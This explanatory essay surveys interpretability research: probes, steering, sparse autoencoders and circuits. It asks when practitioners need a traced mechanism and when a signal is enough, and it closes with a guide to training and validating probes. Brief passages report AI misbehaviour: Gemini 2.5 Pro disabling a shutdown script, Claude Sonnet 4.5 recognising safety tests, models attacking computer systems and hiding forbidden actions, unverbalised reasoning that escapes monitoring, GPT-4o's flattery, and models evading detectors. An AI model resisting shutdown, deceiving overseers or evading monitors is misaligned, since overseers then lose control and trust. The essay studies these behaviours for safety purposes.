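# How much practitioners need to understand of a model's internals for interpretability to be useful

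## What it means to know a signal or a mechanism inside a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. The field exists because neural networks are trained rather than written by hand. Developers choose an architecture, data and a training procedure, and the procedure sets billions of numbers. Developers can inspect every number and still not know why the model refuses one request and grants another.

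People turn to interpretability to watch a deployed model for signs of trouble, change its behaviour, correct its errors, find out why it failed, explain a decision to the person it affects, or check for faults that tests have missed. How much they need to understand for each job is in dispute. It is fairly easy to find some trace of a concept in a model, but working out how the model arrives at that trace is slow, and the resulting account is usually incomplete. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this.

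### Inside the network

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which reads the list and adds something to it. The list at one layer, for one input, is an activation. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation is 4,096 numbers long. Its roughly eight billion parameters stay fixed once training ends, but its activations change with every input.

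Researchers have often found individual numbers among the 4,096 that respond to several unrelated concepts, so many look for directions instead. A direction gives each number in the list a fixed positive or negative weight. To measure how strongly a direction is present, researchers multiply each number in the activation by its weight and add up the results. If the total is high whenever the text concerns Paris and low otherwise, the direction tracks Paris. Not every concept behaves this neatly, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

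A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. In its simplest form, it learns one direction and a cut-off from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that represents each activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept.

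Probes and SAEs are only tools for observation. To find out whether something inside a model affects its behavior, a researcher has to intervene by changing an internal value and observing what changes downstream. The best-known intervention is steering, which replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where *v* is a direction and α sets the size of the change. A researcher can also delete a direction *w* by subtracting from *h* its component along *w*, or copy an activation from one run of the model into another, which is called activation patching.

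Researchers who want to know how a model's parts work together look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. For a single input, they may draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output.

### Three grades of knowledge

Someone with signal-level understanding of a concept can read or alter it in the model's activations without knowing how the model computes it or what later layers do with it. Someone with mechanistic understanding knows the steps by which the model's parts turn an input into a result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) applies to neural networks the definition of a mechanism by the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who describe it as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Many researchers use "mechanistic" more loosely. Barez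 and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it engages with the internals and backs a causal claim with an intervention, so a well-tested steering direction qualifies, although it is still a signal under the narrower definition.

Researchers can know a signal inside a model to three degrees. A concept is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. It is causally effective if changing it inside the model changes the output. At the third degree, researchers have traced the computation from the input to the signal and from the signal to the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains which claims different kinds of evidence support, using the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. The first two rows below follow the paper's lists, and the last row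 extends the idea to a traced computation.

| Grade | Evidence | One may say | One may not yet say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Causally effective | Altering the activations alters how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will survive new jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusal) |
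| Traced | Researchers have followed the steps and tested them by intervention | These steps produce refusal on the inputs studied, and here is what they imply for others | No other route leads to refusal |

Joshi and colleagues put counterfactuals on the top rung instead, such as whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it failed to refuse. Even if the change would have worked on that prompt, the finding does not carry over to other prompts without an account of how the model's parts depend on one another. Tracing the computation is one way to get that account.

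A signal can be decodable without being causally effective, and causally effective without being easily decodable. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision model to count black shapes in simple synthetic images until it made no errors. They then probed it for the count, and separately copied activations between images with different numbers of shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from any patch that held a shape with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but swapping their activations could change the answer from one to two. This is a toy model, though the pattern held across 20 sets of images. The grades therefore need not be reached in order, and a weak probe result does not show that a part of the network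 has no effect on the output.

A probe can find the correct answer in a language model's activations even when the model answers incorrectly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with seven to eight billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Probes on the models' activations identified the larger number 93 to 99% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Such a probe would help someone who wanted to know which number is larger, but would mislead someone who used it to predict the model's answer.

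Inspecting the probe itself also cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements into SAE features. They found that the features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour, and that only intervention could tell them apart.

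Changing a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a direction shows that the direction can serve as a handle on that behaviour, a term close to the one Joshi and colleagues use. It does not show that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, or that no other direction would work. If the push fails, that is only weak evidence that the model does not use the direction, because a redundant copy of the information elsewhere in the network may keep the behaviour going, as Barez and colleagues point out.

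The field's vocabulary makes it hard to tell how strong the evidence for a claim is. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs like "encodes". They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings, and their method, which assigns each verb a usual causal strength, involves a good deal of judgement. Still, a practitioner who reads that a model "encodes" honesty should check how strong the evidence for that claim is.

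### An example: ten or more

A hypothetical model reads a typed whole number and decides whether it is at least 10. A researcher finds a direction in its activations that is strong for 10 to 99 and weak for 1 to 9. The model might produce this signal by working out the number's value and comparing it with 10, or by counting the digits and checking whether there are at least two.

The two designs give the same answers on whole numbers from 1 to 99, because every one-digit number in that range is below 10 and every two-digit number is not. A probe can therefore score perfectly on either design, and more data from the same range won't distinguish them. Steering won't distinguish them either. If the researcher adds the direction while the model reads 7, the later layers produce "at least 10" in both cases, because the addition comes after the point where the designs differ. So a researcher can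 decode the signal and steer with it perfectly without knowing how the model computes it.

Given the input "07", a model that compares values leaves the signal off because 7 is below 10, while a model that counts digits switches it on because there are two. The same is true of "-12", which is below 10 but has two digits.

Whether practitioners need to know how a model computes a signal depends on the job. Suppose a warehouse uses the signal to send every order for ten or more items to a clerk, and the order form accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 99 and strips leading zeros. Comparing values and counting digits then give the same result, so the signal is enough and tracing its computation would be wasted effort. But suppose a software update starts padding quantities to two digits. This changes nothing if the model compares values, but if it counts digits, every order now goes to the clerk.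 Nobody could have predicted which would happen from the signal and its excellent record.

A person who knows that the model counts digits will think at once of testing "07", "-12" and "007". A tester who lacked that knowledge and never opened the model could still have caught the fault with one query, "07". That is a real objection to looking for mechanisms, but the tester would have had to think of "07" unaided. Well-chosen odd inputs can even reveal the mechanism from outside. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of work, in which researchers map a system's errors on edge cases to find the signature of a particular algorithm.

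The researcher could tell the two designs apart from inside the model, without testing it on "07". A model that counts digits must represent the digit count somewhere before the signal appears. The researcher would copy that earlier activation from a run on 12 into a run on 7 and leave everything else unchanged. The signal would then turn on in a model that counts digits but stay off in one that compares values, even if the digit count can also be decoded from that activation.

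Real language models are messier than either design. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky et al., 2025) had six models rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Distance in value accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance (how many single-character changes turn one string into the other) for about 21%. A combination of the two accounted for 73%. Telling the models to treat the digits as integers reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it. The paper then tested questions on which the two measures disagree, such as whether 231 or 357 is closer to 331. The right answer is 357, but 231 differs from 331 by only one digit, and this kind of string similarity led to wrong answers.

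Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, also found a mixture in the activations. The size of a number, on a logarithmic scale, explained 55 to 63% of the variation in how far apart numbers lie, and digit count explained 8 to 15%. These shares describe what the activations contain, not what the model uses. In early layers, where the size pattern was faintest, pushing activations along the size direction had about four times the effect of pushing them along random directions. In later layers, where the pattern was clearest, the effect was barely above random.

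### How far down a mechanism goes

Learning that the invented model counts digits answers the question about "07" but raises the question of how the model counts. One could answer that by identifying the parts that detect each digit and the part that adds up the detections, and then ask how the detectors work. Williams and colleagues describe mechanisms in general as nested in this way. A biologist may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step or explain it in terms of ion channels. They argue that no single level is the true mechanism, and that which level matters depends on what the researcher is trying to do.

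The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help to sort the answers. The computational level describes the task, such as flagging numbers of at least 10. The algorithmic level gives the procedure, such as counting the digits and checking whether there are at least two. The implementation level covers the machinery, which for a neural network means matrix multiplications on chips. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that we already know essentially everything about the implementation level, formally speaking, but that this has not brought understanding. People still lack the algorithm and its location. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a satisfactory explanation consists of a "what", the high-level algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network.

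Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a demanding standard for explaining a mechanism inside a model. The explanation should give a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps, and its intermediate steps should match the model's own. Matching the model's outputs is not enough. For example, if a system counts the digits in a number, "it compares the value with 10" can account for every output for inputs from 1 to 99, but the explanation is wrong because the system doesn't make that comparison.

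Researchers seldom meet that standard in full, and later work may revise even careful explanations. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups, such as addition on a clock face. One team worked out the algorithm that the networks had learned. A second team argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. A third then showed that both accounts were incomplete and proposed a framework covering the two. Tiny networks trained on exact mathematical tasks are about as favourable a setting as the field has.

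Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think an explanation of a model has to be complete to be useful. They endorse a maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and they say the scale should depend on the purpose. Guarantees about a safety-critical system may require very precise explanations, while a coarse one might be enough to monitor or steer a model. They offer this as a philosophical point and do not test it on any task.

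Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole. Testers cannot try every input, they say, and people can anticipate behaviour in new situations only if they know how the system's parts are organised. Kästner and Crook recommend using the methods of the life sciences by breaking a capacity down into sub-functions, assigning each to a part of the system, and building the system back up to check the explanation.

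One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability testing had not made this error foreseeable, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the image does not explain why CLIP goes by the label and not the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures and to text, which made the error easy to explain and predict. The case supports Kästner and Crook's view that looking inside a model is valuable. It gives less support to the demand to understand the whole model, because a modest fact about some of CLIP's neurons was enough. That fact is more than a bare signal, since it identifies what activates the neurons, but it is far less than a traced path from pixels to answer.

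## What would show that a mechanism is needed, and who holds that it is

Disputes like the one over CLIP are hard to settle, partly because people who say a mechanism is needed may be making any of three claims.

Some people who say a mechanism is needed mean that no simpler method does the task as well. Others mean only that, although probes, prompts or plain testing would do the job, someone who knows the mechanism does it more safely or with fewer resources. Still others mean that nobody would have invented probes and steering without research on mechanisms.

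The tester who catches the digit-counting model with the single query "07" shows that finding that fault did not require knowing the mechanism. It would take other evidence to show whether someone who knew that the model counts digits would have found the fault sooner, and different evidence again to show where the idea of probing came from.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
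| A mechanism is indispensable for a task | Skilled people try prompting, fine-tuning, probes and steering, all of them fall short, and a method based on the mechanism succeeds | One simpler method does as well |
| A mechanism makes a task cheaper or safer | The method costs less in total, has fewer side effects, or keeps working when conditions change | A simpler method costs less and holds up as well under the same change |
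| Research on mechanisms was needed to invent signal methods | A signal method rests on a finding about mechanisms, and nobody reached it by another route | The method came first, or came from elsewhere |

The claim that a task requires understanding a model's mechanism is easier to refute than to prove. A single success with a simpler method refutes it for that task, but when a mechanistic method outperforms simpler ones, a better prompt or probe could still overturn the result. The most supporters can hope for is a task on which capable people have tried hard with simple methods and failed.

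Any advantage from knowing the mechanism is difficult to measure because much of it may appear only when conditions change. In the warehouse example, the comparison would have to continue past the software update that pads quantities to two digits. A study that compares two tools only on familiar data cannot show which is safer. The comparison also has to count the research work that went into finding the mechanism.

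### Did probes and steering come out of research on mechanisms?

Linear probes came before work on tracing computations in language models, which is evidence against the view that probes need a mechanism. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, and their paper heads the list of probing studies in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues of more than 200 papers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed some of the basic mathematics for tracing computations in 2021, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

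Some work called mechanistic interpretability is at least as old as probes, since Amodei dates the study of neurons in vision models to 2014. But a linear probe doesn't depend on that work, because anyone can train one without a theory of what the network does with its activations.

There is a better case that research on mechanisms contributed to model editing, in which researchers change a model's parameters to alter a fact or a behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) connects several editing methods to a 2021 proposal that certain layers work like a memory, matching patterns in the input and retrieving what goes with them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts credits improvements in steering to causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network's internals match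 a proposed algorithm. These cases show that research on mechanisms influenced the methods, but researchers might have reached the same methods by trial and error.

Even where the historical claim is true, it is relevant to what to fund, not to what a practitioner must know. A company can run a probe or edit a model without repeating the research behind the method.

### The case for signals and partial understanding

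On 1 December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now chooses concrete safety problems and measures progress on them, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They say most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models that act over many steps and reason at length. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the experiments harder to interpret.

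The team's rule is to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to add complexity only when these fail. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task. The team read the model's reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, so the team did not investigate further. The team's main example is Anthropic's use of steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to treat safety tests as tests. The steering worked even though the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

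These cases refute the claim that useful work always requires understanding a mechanism, but they cannot show that no task requires it. The team is also less likely to come across such a task because it favours problems with measurable feedback, and a search for faults that no test has revealed provides little such feedback. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but fail on a model that deceives strategically. They also call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and do not rule out that it could succeed with time.

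The post also makes a modest version of the historical claim. The team thinks that steering Claude was not mechanistic interpretability, but that people from that field were the right ones to do it because they had learned to work with model internals. This is a reason to value the training, regardless of one's view of the field's original goal.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), go further and doubt that mechanistic explanations of large models are attainable at all. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could distil its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, the model could perhaps be far smaller. They expect a short account to leave out the odd cases, where the risks often are. They would rather work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the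 weather without tracking every molecule. Their approach, called representation engineering, finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and Hendrycks helped to develop it.

The compression argument is strong against explanations of a whole model but weaker against explanations of one behaviour. The short explanation "This model counts digits" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it still predicts the odd inputs that a tester might miss. The argument also applies to representation engineering, since a single direction compresses a model even more than a circuit does.

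Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger when it draws on the field's record. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, did one task, and found a group of components that seemed to carry it out. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. This is poor evidence that finding a mechanism takes less work or is safer than the alternatives, but it does not show that a fuller account would have failed in the same way.

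Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, uses a parable to argue for simple methods. In 2015 a Google image app labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines a gifted researcher, Alice, who studies the model's neurons and weights and supports a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When somebody edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, it begins to label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices how few Black people it contains. He suggests making the data more representative and retraining, which mostly fixes the problem.

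The parable shows that researchers should weigh a study of mechanisms against every other way of solving the problem, including methods outside interpretability. It is not evidence that working on the data beats studying mechanisms, because Casper made up both outcomes. Google's actual remedy, still in place in 2018, was to stop the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. Casper grants that Alice's work might lead to something useful later.

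### The case for mechanisms

Amodei argues that developers currently cannot predict whether a model will do something harmful, and have trouble ruling it out, because they do not understand its internal mechanisms. He considers deception especially hard to detect by testing from outside, since a deceptive model would behave well under test. He adds that developers find jailbreaks only by chance, whereas a view of the internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding many kinds of fault, and in 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

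A large set of good signals might detect most problems without anybody tracing a computation. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so the MRI metaphor fits signals rather well. But Amodei's argument for mechanisms is much stronger when the goal is to rule a problem out, because a detector that finds nothing may have missed a fault that takes a form it can't detect.

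Amodei admits that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value. He describes one step towards closing it, an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team found the flaw, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. The tools helped, but the exercise doesn't show that the teams needed them.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues for pursuing full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging software with print statements. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A real debugger exposes wrong assumptions that the programmer did not know about. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and someone who has only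 found that a safety method works has no idea when it will stop working. Knowing why it works helps them judge which changes would break it.

The warehouse example supports this reasoning, but whether anyone can build such a debugger for a large network is an open question. Gao reports that researchers can now explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, in models they trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen whole attention heads. Gao wants researchers to measure progress by replacing parts of a model with what their explanations predict and checking whether the model still performs as well. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind, and allows that full understanding might not be possible.

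One reader of Gao's post replied that full understanding is out of reach even for a single question, because a perfect answer would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns it. Another argued that signals are useful only up to a point, because developers who use a signal to correct a model may reward versions of the model that evade it. Knowledge of the mechanism might let developers repair the cause, and might be harder for a model to evade. One could test whether relying on a mechanism is safer by training similar models against each kind of detector and seeing which detector fails first.

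Potts defends analysis in general. He compares engineers who reject theory to epidemiologists who think they can do without genetics. In reply to doubts that neural networks are too complex to understand, he argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them, and that biologists are not discouraged by the complexity of life. He lists cases in which analysis led to better models. In 2013, two researchers designed a leading image classifier using a new method of visualising networks. Later, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better versions of a rival architecture. These examples count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

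On safety, though, Potts could not name a success in August 2025. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody identified a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. DeepMind's team could soon cite the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a safety success, but that steering relied on knowledge of a signal, not of a mechanism.

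Other defenders object to requiring a practical benefit in advance. David Bau (2025) answered the DeepMind post at a workshop with *In Defense of Curiosity*, which tells the story of Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise his position as a case for curiosity-driven research, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. This is a sound reason for a field to keep some open-ended work going, but it gives little guidance to a practitioner who has to choose a method now.

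A related criticism is that judging interpretability work by metrics crowds out understanding. Critics say that studying a model's internals takes more resources than studying it from outside, so if both compete on the same metric, the projects that survive will be those that improved it, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. One method they criticize is the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained it to turn an activation into a written description from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Nobody can trace which part of the activation produced which part of the description, and the description may include things the activation does not contain.

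The critics are right that this is not a mechanism, but early evidence goes against their suspicion that such tools will fail in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents equipped with the tool beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Nanda and colleagues reply to the general charge that a metric can itself measure understanding. For example, researchers can hide a goal in a model and ask others to find it, or use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. A field that chose such tasks would still reward insight, but only insight that helps with a task someone has thought to set.

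### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact to produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team had shifted substantially towards research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction. It now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic science of model cognition and generalisation.

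Lindsey gives two reasons based on the current needs of safety work. First, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Second, AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

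None of this shows that mechanisms are unnecessary. Lindsey argues that the case for looking inside models has become more urgent, and finding root causes may well require more than a signal. The change also fits Amodei's goal for 2027, since a team can try to detect most problems without first decomposing the whole network. Still, two leading teams that had pursued full understanding now put more of their effort into nearer-term work, which is some evidence of what experienced researchers expect to help soonest. The two decisions are not independent, because the DeepMind team took its main example from Lindsey's group.

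### Judging insights by the decisions they enable

Orgad and colleagues propose a test that both camps could use. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They grade the work on concreteness (how precisely it specifies the action) and validation (how good the evidence is that the action helps). A statement like "This could inform safety research" scores low on both, while an editing method with exact instructions and measured results scores high.

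For work that changes a model's output, they want comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods. The insight should also apply in other settings, and acting on it should leave unrelated abilities intact. An explanation should correctly identify the parts of the model that produce the behavior. For instance, if researchers say they have found the comparison step in a model's sorting procedure, they should be able to make the model swap two chosen items by intervening on that step. An explanation meant to help people use a model should lead them to better decisions than they would make without it.

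The proposal does not require every project to be useful immediately, and Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work remains necessary. They also claim that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. By their own standard this claim is weakly validated, because they acknowledge that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is still largely unsolved. It may be true, but so far it rests on an argument about the limits of testing rather than a demonstrated success.

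Zhang and colleagues are enthusiastic about applying interpretability, yet they write that it "remains unclear" whether mechanistic interpretability is indispensable for any practical task, or whether it is an alternative or a complement to other tools. They count probing and steering as mechanistic interpretability, so their doubt covers signals as well as traced computations. Knowing where to intervene does not by itself make an intervention safe. They note that edits guided by interpretability often have unintended effects, and that changing very few neurons can badly damage a model's general command of language.

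Practitioners can only learn whether to stop at a signal or go on to a mechanism if the two are compared with each other, not just with prompting and fine-tuning. With the warehouse model, one could give three teams the same number of hours and see which is first to try "07". One team would have no access to the internals, one would have a probe, and one would have the tools to trace the computation.

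## Finding a signal and checking that it means what it seems to

Anyone with labelled examples and access to a model's activations can easily train a probe, but finding out what it has learned to detect takes more work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described trying to detect harmful intent in user prompts to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They ran into several common problems, starting with the data.

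### Choosing a concept and labelling examples

The team first had to define harmful intent. They labeled a prompt harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model complied. A probe trained to detect refusals instead could miss successful jailbreaks, the prompts that matter most, because the model does not refuse them.

Detecting dishonesty needs similar care, because a model that gives a false answer may not know the true one. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave under pressure from the user. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally, because the probes might otherwise have learned to detect ignorance.

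The next step is to collect examples with and without the concept. The typical error is that the two groups also differ in some other way. Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another, then noticed that the harmful prompts were all instructions while the harmless set included questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar fault in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. The ChatGPT texts ended more often in a full stop, and the human texts more often in a space. A detector that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

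A probe that has learned such a correlate will also do well on held-out examples from the same dataset, because they contain the correlate too. Running the probe over a lot of ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages can reveal the problem. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this with 2.8 million tokens, their probe for ChatGPT's writing responded most strongly to punctuation.

The labels may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that many sentences labelled grammatical in a well-known dataset were ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the dataset's labels.

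For rare behaviour there may be only a handful of positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that adding many negative examples helps. With one to ten positives, their best probes gained about 0.05 in AUC over probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. But when the synthetic examples outnumbered the real ones by ten or twenty to one, the probes got worse, apparently because they were learning the style of the generated text.

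### Choosing a layer and training the probe

A concept may be easy to read at one layer and hard at another. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe for the object in the picture was wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with the error rate falling almost continuously in between. Other concepts may not follow that pattern, so practitioners usually try several layers and compare the results on examples kept out of training, called validation data.

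In a language model, one must also choose which token to read. Smith and colleagues got their most reliable results from layer 20. They found that reading the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well as taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt. They suspect that the model gathers information about the whole prompt at that marker.

A linear probe multiplies the activation *h* by a list of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

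*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For *n* examples, with label *y* = 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the concept is present and the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the probe gives it 0.01, the example adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Training the probe does not change the model's own parameters.

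An even simpler method is to subtract the average activation over the negative examples from the average over the positive ones. The difference is a direction, and finding it requires no training.

### When the probe does the work

A probe for Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, which is usually enough to separate a thousand examples perfectly even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training data therefore means little, and even accuracy on new data may have little to do with what the model has learned. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained image network and found that its random layers were enough to reduce the error in recognising handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

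*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify which of 45 parts of speech each word was. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

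| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it was also far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably make it more selective.

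Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make the word easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, so it may not be a fair comparison for a task that depends on context.

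When a probe has low selectivity, its accuracy cannot show whether it has memorised its answers, as Barez and colleagues note. Even a probe with high selectivity may detect the wrong thing. A probe meant to detect harmful intent would easily pass a test with random labels if it detected question marks instead, because it would still be responding to something real in the activations.

A control is therefore most useful when it targets a shortcut that researchers have reason to suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same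 position, which left position as informative as before but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

### Setting a threshold

A probe produces a score, and its users must choose a threshold above which they act on it. They usually try many thresholds on validation data and keep the one that best balances misses and false alarms. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to how one will perform in use. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial activations whose true features the researchers knew, linear probes had an average AUC of 0.9999. With the best threshold for each feature, their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of positives caught, was 0.974.

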